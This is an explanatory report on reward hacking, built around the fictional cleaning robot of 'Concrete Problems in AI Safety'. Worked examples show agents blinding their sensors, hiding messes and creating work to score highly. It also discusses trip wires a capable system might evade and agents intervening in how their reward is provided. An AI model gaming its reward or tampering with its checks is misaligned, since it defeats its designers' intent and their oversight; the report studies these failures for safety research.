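# The cleaning robot that hides messes or blinds itself: reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

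## The 2016 paper and its cleaning robot

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns high reward in a way that defeats its designer's intent. In an often-repeated example, an office robot rewarded for an environment free of messes switches off its vision instead of cleaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced this robot as the running example in a survey of five ways such systems can go wrong. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by language models that uses theories from criminology, cites the 2016 paper for the recognition of reward hacking as a practical safety problem.

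The paper had six authors. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. Amodei and Olah contributed equally. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about six months old. Amodei moved to OpenAI that summer.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges from a machine learning system because its designers specified the wrong objective, took too little care over the learning process, or made some other implementation error. In an accident, a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful results that the designer did not expect. The paper supports work on privacy, security, fairness and the economic effects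 of AI, but these fall outside its definition and it does not address them.

Public discussion of such accidents had mostly concerned superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, and the damage one could do if its goal were badly specified. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without these extreme scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They preferred to address problems with the methods then in use, and for each of the five they proposed experiments that a laboratory could start at once. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, described the five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems. Amodei and colleagues expected the problems to grow as systems relied more on trial-and-error learning, worked in more complex environments and gained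 more autonomy. A machine that runs an industrial process has more scope to do harm than a speech recogniser that only prints a suggestion, because it can do damage before anyone steps in.

### How a reward stands in for a clean office

Most of the paper's argument concerns reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A cleaning robot in training tries an action and receives a number, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the robot's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The reward function calculates the reward from what happens in the office or from what the robot's sensors register.

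The designer wants an office that is actually clean, but no instrument can measure this true objective directly. The designer therefore picks a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as the number of messes the robot sees, where fewer is better. Amodei and colleagues give an example of how much the two can differ. The designer might really care how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training run, so the training relies on something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

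Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, wrote the designer's task down formally. Call the true reward function r\* and the proxy r̃. If s₁, s₂, … , s_H are the states of the office over H steps of work, the robot's best policy under the proxy is the one with the highest expected value of

r̃(s₁) + r̃(s₂) + … + r̃(s_H).

The designer succeeds if the robot's behaviour also scores well when the true reward r\* replaces the proxy r̃ in the sum. The robot's optimisation doesn't check this, because it doesn't include r\*. Osei (2026) concludes in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* that optimisation can push a system towards the gap between the proxy and the true objective instead of closing it. Osei calls this specification gaming, and other writers call it reward gaming. Both terms mean the same as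 reward hacking.

### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues sort their problems by the point at which the design went wrong, and they give the robot a mishap for each.

In the first group, the designer has written down the wrong objective, so even perfect learning from unlimited data would lead to harm. One such problem is negative side effects. Suppose the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. It will probably knock the vase over, because that is quicker than going around. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and a list of every possible disruption may never be complete. A reward function that covers only one feature of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. The other problem in this group is reward hacking, where the robot hides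 messes or stops itself from seeing them. It then leaves the cleaning undone, whereas the robot that breaks the vase still delivers the box.

The second group contains one problem, scalable oversight. The designer knows the right objective, or has some way of evaluating it, but cannot evaluate it often. For example, the robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can ask only so often. Between questions it has to extrapolate, and if it does so badly, it may throw away someone's phone.

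In the third group, the objective is correct and the problems come from learning. A robot has to experiment to find good mopping strategies, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. This is the problem of safe exploration, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes as arguably the most studied of the five. The remaining problem, robustness to distributional shift, arises when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. A robot trained on factory floors may use harsh cleaning materials in an office. If the office has pets and the robot has never encountered one, it may try to wash them with soap. The paper emphasizes that such a system can be wrong but highly confident, so nobody gets a warning.

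### What the paper says the robot might do

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a "fictional" robot whose job is to clean up messes in an office with common cleaning tools. Amodei and colleagues did not build such a robot or report any experiments with one, and they present all of its reward hacking as things it "might" do.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" supposes that the robot earns its reward when its surroundings contain no mess, and lists three things it might do. It might "disable its vision so that it won't find any messes" (blinding), "cover over messes with materials it can't see through" (covering), or "simply hide when humans are around" so that they cannot tell it about new types of mess (hiding). Blinding includes blocking the sensor as well as disabling it. Hiding presupposes that people can add to the robot's list of what counts as a mess, which they can't do if they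 can't find the robot.

When the paper returns to the example in its fourth section, it shortens the first possibility to the robot closing its eyes. It also changes the reward, which the robot now earns "for not seeing any messes". The earlier reward, for an environment free of messes, sounds like the true objective, and a robot that blinds itself earns that reward only if its own senses decide whether the environment is clean. The same passage adds that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may create work for itself. In the fifth section, a mess goes under the rug, which fools the user, whereas the original phrase about opaque materials mentions only what the robot can see. A good rug hides a mess from both the robot and the user, and covering a mess in the full sense means hiding it from any ordinary look.

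The wording of the example was already changing in the week of publication. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), an announcement by Christiano and Greg Brockman dated 21 June, describes an agent that is meant to minimise the number of dirty surfaces in a building but either avoids looking for them or makes new ones to clean. An agent with exactly that reward would gain nothing from making new ones, since that would only help if it were rewarded for each act of cleaning. Olah's post for Google, a day later, mentions only covering up messes.

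Amodei and colleagues present reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, an older idea in which a system tampers with the mechanism that computes or delivers its reward. Their example is a game-playing program that interferes with the sensor that counts the score. A cleaning robot can cover a mess without such tampering. Its camera and reward function still work as designed, and the robot changes only the scene in front of the camera.

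### Amodei's retelling, and why he wanted concrete cases

Two months after publication, Amodei discussed the paper with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Conn (2016) published the conversation for the Future of Life Institute in *Transcript*. In this version, the objective function amounts to "how much dirt can you see around you?", and the robot either closes its eyes or shovels the messes under a desk or into a closet. (The transcript prints the answer under Baum's name, but it is plainly Amodei's.) Amodei then compared the robot to a human cleaner. He said most cleaners are honest, but a dishonest one whom nobody checked might find it easier to push everything into a closet where the employer was unlikely to look.

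Comparing the robot to a dishonest cleaner makes the example easy to grasp, but a dishonest cleaner knows what the employer wants and hides the failure to deliver it. The robot in the paper needs no such knowledge, because closing its eyes is a valid way to earn its reward. Amodei described the machine learning systems of the time as literal-minded.

When Baum asked whether a machine would really find it hard to tell rubbish from belongings, Amodei said that he was fairly optimistic about that case and that the robot was meant as "kind of a parable" about how subtle human preferences can be. For example, a valuable concert ticket becomes rubbish once the concert is over.

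Amodei told Baum that he had found a gap between two bodies of writing. Machine learning researchers had studied pieces of the problem in scattered papers, often tied to a single application. Writers from outside the field, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had warned about machines smarter than humans, and he found their work thought-provoking but remote from any system he could test. He wanted problems, like the cleaning robot's, on which a researcher could run an experiment, see which part of the problem appeared, and try again. By his account, this approach won over even Oren Etzioni, a vocal sceptic of long-term AI risk, who told a reporter that the right people were asking the right questions.

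Amodei gave a fuller version a year later in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. The safety community's talk of utility functions and incentives had struck him as too abstract to act on, while many machine learning researchers took AI safety to mean a fear of machines rising up against their creators. He therefore looked for a "short term bridge", a problem that researchers could test now and that was similar in kind to the future one. He argued that the same kind of fault could arise in a very powerful system, a simple game-playing program, or a robot cleaning a house. He also acknowledged that lessons from small systems may not carry over to powerful ones. Some of his colleagues at OpenAI saw the resulting work as ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to the long-term problem.

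The cleaning robot is fictional, so it is concrete only in that anyone can picture it, and it is not evidence that trained systems behave this way. By the time Amodei spoke to Wiblin, he had a real example. In a boat-racing game, a program that earned points for hitting targets along the course found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race.

### The textbook vacuum cleaner

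Students of AI had known a similar example for two decades. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) considered how to judge an agent that vacuums a dirty floor. They suggested measuring the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, but warned in a footnote that some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score.

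In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the agent cleans the floor, dumps everything back and cleans it up again, so it no longer needs to fetch dirt from outside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite this version as a standard case of reward hacking, in which a vacuum cleaner ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. Amodei and colleagues describe the same trick as creating work. It differs from the robot blinding itself or covering messes because the robot repeatedly removes real dirt.

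The textbook recommends rewarding the state of the floor, for example with one point for each clean square at each time step. Its general rule is to measure what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. It also rules out letting the agent judge its own success, since an agent could then score perfectly by deluding itself. The 2016 office robot follows the first piece of advice, because it is rewarded for a clean environment rather than for the dirt it collects. The second is harder to follow because the robot's own camera supplies the evidence. Russell and Norvig had also conceded in 1995 that measuring how clean a floor is takes more than weighing the dirt.

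## Choosing what to reward, and how the robot can cheat

A designer who follows the textbook's advice will base the reward on the state of the office, and will usually have to rely on the robot's camera to judge that state. The small office below, an example invented for this report, shows what can happen as a result.

The office has 10 messes and the robot works for 20 steps. After each step it receives a reward equal to minus the number of messes its camera detects, so the highest possible reward is 0 per step. Cleaning a mess takes two steps. Covering a mess takes one step, and so does switching off the camera for good. No new messes appear.

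A robot that switches off its camera at step 1 never sees a mess again:

0 + 0 + … + 0 = 0.

A robot that covers one mess per step sees 9 messes after the first step, 8 after the second, and none from the tenth step onwards:

−(9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0) = −45.

An honest robot still sees 10 messes after step 1, because it is halfway through the first. It sees 9 after steps 2 and 3, 8 after steps 4 and 5, and so on until the last mess goes at step 20:

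−(10 + 2 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) + 0) = −100.

| Behaviour | Total reward (messes seen) | Total if every real mess counted | Real messes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the camera | 0 | −200 | 10 |
| Cover one mess per step | −45 | −200 | 10 |
| Clean one mess every two steps | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Do nothing | −200 | −200 | 10 |

Only the honest robot leaves the office clean, yet it earns less than either cheat. Covering's advantage over cleaning depends on speed. If cleaning took one step and covering took two, their totals would swap, and the robot would have no reason to cover messes. Better cleaning tools can't make blinding unattractive, though, because no behaviour can total more than 0. Making the camera harder to disable doesn't help much either. Even if disabling it took ten steps, the robot would total −90, which is still more than honest cleaning earns.

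### Paying for work, or for bleach

Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for each mess cleaned. The robot now gains nothing by blinding itself, since it can't clean messes it can't see. Over 20 steps the honest robot earns 10, which is the maximum because each cleaning takes two steps.

Over 40 steps the honest robot still earns 10, because it finishes at step 20 and has nothing left to do. Another robot could clean the ten messes and then repeatedly tip one out (one step) and clean it up (two steps). The remaining 20 steps allow six such rounds with two steps to spare, so it earns 10 + 6 = 16. A designer who tested both robots for only 20 steps would see no difference. A designer who inspected the results after 40 steps might not see one either, if the second robot stood idle for the last two.

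This reward also requires a way to check that a mess is really gone. If the robot gets credit for every mess that drops out of the camera's view, it can earn its first 10 points in ten steps by covering messes.

Amodei and colleagues describe a designer who notices that a cleaning robot's success is ordinarily proportional to how fast it uses supplies such as bleach. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it might use more than it needs or pour it down the drain. Suppose each mess in the invented office takes one cup. A robot that cleans the messes uses 10 cups in 20 steps, while one that pours away a cup per step uses 20 and cleans nothing. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy explain such mistakes more generally by noting that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help to get it. Here, the reward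 treats using bleach as the goal, though it is only a means to a clean office.

### Six sources of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues listed six general causes that make a good reward hard to choose. They thought looking for such causes was more fruitful than treating each of these rewards as a separate mistake by a careless designer.

Partially observed goals matter most for the cleaning robot. Most reinforcement learning systems of the time assumed that the agent experiences its reward directly, even if it observes the rest of its environment only partially. But an office robot can check whether the office is clean only through a camera with an imperfect view of some of the rooms, so the designer ends up rewarding what the camera shows. The robot exploits this when it blinds itself or covers a mess. Hiding from people also exploits it in a way, because it keeps the robot's list of what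 counts as a mess incomplete.

Goodhart's law is the economists' observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper's example is rewarding the robot for using bleach. Rewarding it for the number of messes it cleans also fits, because that number is a fair sign of a clean office unless the robot can make the messes itself. Feedback loops are a special case in which part of the reward reinforces itself. If an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, they attract more clicks and become still more popular. None of the cleaning robot's tricks works like this, since even a robot that repeatedly makes and cleans up messes earns the same reward each time.

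If a reward is based on an abstract concept, the reward function has to recognise that concept, which may require a neural network. Such networks can fail badly on inputs chosen to fool them. "Mess" is one such concept, so a robot might find a way to arrange rubbish that the network doesn't classify as a mess, and then it wouldn't need to hide the rubbish.

The paper uses the term "complicated systems" to refer to ordinary bugs, which become more likely as the agent and its range of strategies grow. In Super Mario, a player can in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game. A cleaning robot might come across a bug in the program that counts messes.

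The last source is environmental embedding. Some physical device has to compute the reward, which makes wireheading possible. Amodei and colleagues considered it particularly hard to avoid. They were especially concerned about systems in which a person helps supply the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

Blinding doesn't fit neatly under either the first source, partial observation, or the last, embedding. Amodei and colleagues use closed eyes to illustrate partial observation, but they put a program that tampers with a score sensor under embedding. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. A robot can legitimately change its input by turning its head, but it tampers when it changes how its observations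 relate to what matters for the task beyond the range the designer intended. They illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like little pictures taped to a camera lens. Blinding is input tampering, and covering a mess may be too.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that if the robot and the reward function share a camera, the robot may need the picture to do its work, which gives it a reason to keep the picture accurate. That reason disappears in the invented office, where a blinded robot already earns the maximum reward and has nothing left to look for. Giving the reward function its own camera could make matters worse, because the robot could then block that camera and still see through its own.

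### The correct reward is too complicated to use

Amodei and colleagues note that even when the robot can observe only part of the office, there is always a reward function, written in terms of its actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective. This function uses a belief state, which is the probability of each possible condition of the office given everything the robot has done and seen. The designer could set the reward to minus the number of real messes expected under those probabilities.

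In the invented office, this reward ranks the behaviours correctly. Honest cleaning totals −100. A robot that switches off its camera totals −200, because it has just seen ten messes and done nothing to remove them, so the expected number stays at 10. Covering the messes also totals −200, because the record includes the robot putting something on top of each one.

However, the reward now depends on the whole history. Amodei and colleagues say it involves "complicated long-term dependencies" and is often "prohibitively hard to use in practice". With just ten messes, each either present or gone, the office can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In a real office, people also drop new rubbish while the robot is elsewhere, so the calculation has to include how likely that is and which of the robot's actions really clean.

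Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. If some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the job, then a reward function that takes the full history into account can be written to reward the robot only as long as it has followed that rule. Such a reward rules out tampering with the input, but a designer who could write it might as well program the rule directly. Also, in an unfamiliar or unpredictable office, a reliable rule usually exists only if the robot's observations carry some information about the messes.

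### When an incomplete reward is harmless

Designers therefore make do with proxies that leave things out. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this is safe, also using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot looks after a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its policy is a list of the rooms it cleans, and its total reward is the sum of those rooms' values. There is no camera to fool, so the example isolates the harm that comes from leaving something out.

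Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1], one point each for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and the proxy is [1, 0, 0], which rewards only cleaning the attic. Under the proxy, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0. Under the true reward, they earn 1 and 2. A robot could therefore raise its proxy reward while leaving fewer rooms clean.

A proxy of [1, 1, 0], which leaves out only the kitchen, is safe in this sense. To gain a point under the proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. The most it can give up in exchange is the kitchen, worth one point, so the true total never falls. The robot may still leave the kitchen dirty, because the proxy doesn't reward cleaning it.

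Skalse and colleagues turn this into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under the reward functions R₁ and R₂. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies Π and an environment, if Π contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

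A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one function while lowering it under the other. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. The office with ten messes gives a hackable pair. Let R₁ penalize the messes the robot sees and R₂ the messes that exist. If the robot switches from cleaning honestly to blinding itself, its return rises from −100 to 0 under R₁ but falls from −100 to −200 under R₂.

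A reward that covers every room can still cause trouble if its values are coarse. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, that reward is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (truly worth 3).

This kind of safety is also fragile. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the robot may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. In the three-room example, suppose one robot cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives the first robot ½ and the second 0, but their true scores are ½ and 1, so the proxy that was safe for all-or-nothing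 policies is now hackable. The result still holds even if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy. But for a finite set of policies that differ in what they do, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". A pair counts as hackable if some improvement in the proxy could do harm, even if training would never find that improvement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to tell whether the resulting policy does good or harm. Under the attic-only proxy, for example, a robot that cleans the whole house also gets the maximum reward.

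*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues. Given a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, the proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy in the ten-mess office is hackable under this definition too. If the reference policy is honest cleaning, what the camera sees matches the real messes at every step, but the best policy under the proxy is for the robot to blind itself, which earns a true reward of −200, compared with −100 for honest cleaning.

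### Would a trained robot find the trick?

These totals show which behaviour earns the most reward, but not whether training would produce it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes the common assumption that a trained system will seek reward itself. Training can instead give a system habits that earned reward in the past without making reward its goal.

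Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to the tidying, such as a tendency to grab trash near the centre of the visual field. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it has no reason to seize the button, because training has never reinforced a decision made to get the button pressed.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the best policy, but Turner replies that their conditions fail in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. On this view, the cleaning robot learns to shut its eyes only if it happens to do so during training and the higher reward reinforces the behavior.

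This objection is good against elaborate tricks but weaker against blinding. Suppose the robot in the invented office starts by choosing at random among ten actions, one of which switches off the camera. It has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, chance of avoiding that action for all 20 steps, so it will probably find the trick on its first run. A trick that requires five particular actions in a row would come up only once in 100,000 attempts. Covering messes is also easy to learn, because each covered mess raises the reward immediately and the robot can pick up the habit one mess at a time.

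Turner accepts that a system which hits the reward button early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the system can foresee the consequences. That precaution can't be applied to a robot's own eyes, which are always within its reach. Turner also argues that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it, such as tidying. This stops being true the first time the robot shuts its eyes and gets full reward without tidying.

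Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution a system learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to explore first. Two robots with the same reward might therefore learn different habits, one cleaning and the other blinding itself.

The objection changes the account of the robot's motives more than the example itself. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner complains that the 2016 definition of reward hacking covers both pursuing the reward signal for its own sake and finding an unintended way to score well. Turner considers almost all the cases observed so far to be of the second kind. A robot that learned by accident to shut its eyes would also be of the second kind. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) calls what training does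 in such a case "misspecified-reward exploitation" and distinguishes it from cheating on a task that someone has described to the system.

A note added in 2023 limits Turner's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns, without a model of the world to plan with. The essayist Gwern argues in the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) that the argument can fail even there. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right one. A network with memory, trained in the same way but also given the history of its rewards, pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a switch and then changes over with no further training. Trial and error has therefore produced a system that itself tracks reward.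 A cleaning robot with such a memory, trained in many offices where different things were rewarded, might look for whatever is rewarded in the next one.

*Physics of RL* (2026) supports this with a toy mathematical model in which a greater variety of training tasks makes explicit reasoning about reward more likely to emerge. The model makes strong simplifications, and its author warns against taking the details too seriously. Between 2022 and 2025, Turner also came to think that the pursuit of reward was more likely, partly because language models read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

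### A robot that plans

A robot that plans with a model of the world can find a cheat without first trying it by chance. It predicts the result of each course of action, adds up the rewards and picks the highest total. In the ten-mess office, it would compare totals of 0, −45 and −100 and switch off its camera at the first step. The game-playing program AlphaZero chooses its moves by a search of this kind, and one contributor to the 2024 discussion gives it as an example of a system that does optimise reward.

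For the robot to plan to switch off its camera for reward, its model must predict both what the camera will show once it is off and how the reward depends on the camera. If the model lacks either fact, the robot may clean the office only because it has missed the option with the higher reward. Improving the model, which normally makes a robot more useful, then makes this form of cheating possible.

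Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider a planning agent that must infer its goal from its rewards. People send it a large reward when something in the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that", because the reward is always sent when they are satisfied. It would then have an incentive to take control of the reward. A cleaning robot that learned its goal this way could not tell whether the goal was an office without messes or a picture without messes. If it shut its eyes once to test which one produced the reward, the result would favour the picture.

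## Choosing a defence: the paper's ten remedies

Amodei and colleagues suggest ten ways to prevent reward hacking. They call the ideas preliminary and think a combination might work better than any one alone. Reward capping is the only remedy they apply to the cleaning robot, and they conclude that it fails. The other verdicts in the table are inferences about how each remedy would work in the invented office with ten messes.

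| Remedy | What the designer does | Stops blinding? | Stops covering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward functions | Has a second system look for bad work that earns high reward | Yes, if the checker has its own view | Yes, if it looks under rugs |
| Model lookahead | Rewards the states a plan is expected to reach | Only if the robot predicts messes rather than pictures | Same condition |
| Adversarial blinding | Keeps the robot from learning how its reward arises | Not if it learns by trial and error | Not if it learns by trial and error |
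| Careful engineering | Tests, verifies and isolates parts of the system | Only if the robot cannot disable or block the camera | No |
| Reward capping | Sets a maximum reward | No (the paper's own verdict) | No |
| Counterexample resistance | Trains the mess detector on inputs chosen to fool it | No | No |
| Multiple rewards | Combines several measures | Yes, if one camera is out of reach | No, if the rug fools every camera |
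| Reward pretraining | Fixes the reward function before work starts | No | No |
| Variable indifference | Keeps the robot from optimising chosen parts of its surroundings | In principle | In principle |
| Trip wires | Sets a monitored temptation | Detects it | Detects it, if someone monitors the mess |

### Remedies aimed at other faults

Reward capping limits the robot's reward so that a low-probability exploit with a very large reward is no longer worth pursuing. Amodei and colleagues say that it "can't prevent strategies like the cleaning robot closing its eyes". In the invented office, a blind robot earns 0 per step, no more than it would in a clean office. A cap at 0 or above therefore leaves the totals at 0 for blinding, −45 for covering and −100 for cleaning.

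A lower cap doesn't help either. If the robot can earn at most −1 per step, the totals become −20, −56 and −101. The blind robot gets the maximum at every step, whatever the cap, so cleaning can at best tie. Amodei and colleagues add that the designer might need to cap the total instead. With a total cap of −100, all three behaviours earn −100, and the robot has no reason to prefer cleaning.

Counterexample resistance protects a neural network against inputs chosen to make it err, for example by including such inputs in its training. This might stop the robot from arranging rubbish so that the network fails to recognise it. But a network is correct when it finds no mess in a black picture or a picture of a rug. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy addresses only some kinds of reward hacking. They also mention networks that represent uncertainty about their own weights. Such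 a network might be highly uncertain about a black picture, but probably not about a picture of a rug.

Careful engineering includes practical testing, mathematical proofs that parts of a program behave as specified, and sandboxes that isolate the robot from its reward signal. Amodei and colleagues don't expect these to catch every bug, but hope that a small, highly reliable core could keep the rest of the system in check. However, the robot could blind itself or cover a mess without exploiting a bug. A locked switch would stop it from turning off its camera, but it could still park facing a wall.

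In reward pretraining, the designer trains a reward function in advance, from examples of situations and their rewards or from recordings of behaviour, and then freezes it. The robot can't influence a function that has stopped learning. It would also gain nothing by hiding from people, since they could no longer teach the function about new types of mess. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that the function's inability to improve after pretraining is a drawback and may create other vulnerabilities. If the frozen function counts visible messes, a robot that blinds itself still gets a score of 0.

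In adversarial blinding, the designer hides certain information from the robot so that it can't learn how its reward arises, which should make the reward harder to hack. This could prevent a planning robot from working out that its reward depends on the camera, but a robot that learns by trial and error can still learn to block the camera by chance.

### A second camera

Amodei and colleagues suggest that a combination of several rewards may be harder to hack than one. The designer could build the same measure twice in different hardware, or use different proxies for the same goal, and then take the average or minimum of the rewards.

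Suppose the designer of the invented office adds a ceiling camera that the robot can't reach, and bases the reward on whichever camera sees more messes. A robot that switches off its own camera now earns −10 at every step, because the ceiling camera still sees all ten messes:

20 × (−10) = −200.

Cleaning still totals −100, so it scores better than blinding when the reward uses the worse of the two cameras' readings. If the designer averaged the readings instead, the blind robot would earn −5 per step and total −100, the same as the robot that cleans.

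Covering still totals −45 because a rug hides a mess from both cameras. As Amodei and colleagues acknowledge, some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards in the same way. A different kind of measure, such as scales under the rubbish bin, might distinguish covering a mess from cleaning it up, because the scales would register nothing when the robot covers a mess. But the robot might then put something heavy in the bin instead.

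### Judging a plan in advance

Model lookahead applies to robots that plan. The designer bases the reward on the states the robot predicts rather than on its present state. Amodei and colleagues propose this for a system that could overwrite its own reward function. Once overwritten, the original function can't penalise anything, but before then it can penalise a plan to overwrite it. They compare this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug once taking it, but doesn't want to become an addict.

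When the robot blinds itself or covers a mess, it changes only the input to the reward function. Lookahead doesn't help if the robot predicts camera pictures, because a black picture still scores 0. If it predicts the messes themselves, a plan to switch off the camera scores −200.

Everitt and colleagues examine Bill Hibbard's 2012 solution to such input tampering, which is to base the reward on the robot's beliefs about its surroundings. These beliefs may be a neural network's internal summary of what the robot has seen and done, which the network uses to predict what the robot will see next. The reward function has to interpret this summary correctly. The summary also has to track progress on the task, and training the robot to predict observations encourages this only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

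By that reasoning, a robot that covers messes may be easier to deal with than one that blinds itself. If someone lifts the rug, a robot that has forgotten the mess underneath will predict the wrong picture. If the camera is off for good, the robot can predict every later picture correctly without remembering the messes, because none of the pictures can show them.

Variable indifference is more ambitious. The robot would pursue its reward without trying to change certain other things, such as the reward function or people's behaviour. Amodei and colleagues imagine routing the optimisation around those parts of the environment, but they don't give a procedure. A designer might make the cleaning robot indifferent to its camera and anything that could cover a mess, but the robot has to move its camera to work, and it may have good reasons to move a rug. Amodei and colleagues recognise a related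 difficulty in making sure that the chosen variables are the ones people care about, rather than partially observed versions of them.

### Checkers and trip wires

A reward function normally can't respond when a system exploits it. Amodei and colleagues suggest turning it into an agent that explores the environment for situations that the system rates high in reward but a person would rate low. They compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations of real data and another learns to detect them.

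In the office, the checker could be a second robot that lifts rugs and shows people what it finds, and it could catch both tricks. Amodei and colleagues say it would have to be more powerful than the cleaning robot "in a somewhat subtle sense", which they don't explain. The designer would also have to choose a reward for the checker. If it earned a point for every hidden mess it found, it might start hiding messes itself.

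A trip wire is a weakness that the designer deliberately leaves in the system and monitors. If the robot exploits it, an alarm goes off and the robot stops. Amodei and colleagues say this doesn't solve reward hacking but may reduce the risk or help with diagnosis. They warn that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while still causing harm in less obvious ways.

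Suppose that in the invented office, pressing a decoy camera switch immediately stops the robot. If the robot presses it at step 1, the real camera still sees ten messes, so the robot scores −10. Its shift then ends, leaving it with a better total than the −100 it would get by working honestly. A robot that kept training under this rule would learn to press the decoy. The designer could prevent this by giving a stopped robot −10 for each step it misses, which would bring its total to −200.

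### Rare but thorough inspection

Amodei and colleagues separately propose semi-supervised reinforcement learning for scalable oversight, another of their five problems. The robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but its performance on all of them counts. The true reward might come from a person who examines the office in detail. In one version, the robot can choose when to ask for this evaluation.

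If the robot learned only from the evaluated episodes, it would generally learn very slowly. It therefore needs to find signals that are easier to get and that predict the evaluation, and learn when to trust them. It might discover that asking a person whether the room is clean works well, and later that checking for visible dirt is easier and still useful.

This gives the robot a reason not to hide a mess under a rug. It uses the readily available signals to predict the real reward, so it benefits from keeping them accurate. Amodei and colleagues say that hiding the mess "simply breaks the correspondence between the user's reaction and the real reward signal", and that the robot would therefore avoid doing so. They suggest testing a similar case in Atari games, where a program could alter the displayed score but not the real one.

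A simpler version keeps the camera reward and adds a fine. Suppose that someone inspects the office after a shift with probability p and deducts F points for each remaining mess, including any under a rug. Assume that the inspection can't be fooled. Blinding and covering both leave ten messes, so the expected totals are:

- blinding: 0 − 10pF
- covering: −45 − 10pF
- cleaning: −100

Cleaning beats covering once pF exceeds 5.5, and also beats blinding once pF exceeds 10. If one shift in twenty is followed by an inspection, the fine must therefore exceed 200 points per mess for cleaning to beat both. At 250 points, blinding totals −125 on average and covering −170. A robot that mixed covering with cleaning might need a larger fine. Osei's penalty of 2.0 for each covered mess, which stopped a simulated robot from covering any, is similar to a fine when inspection is guaranteed.

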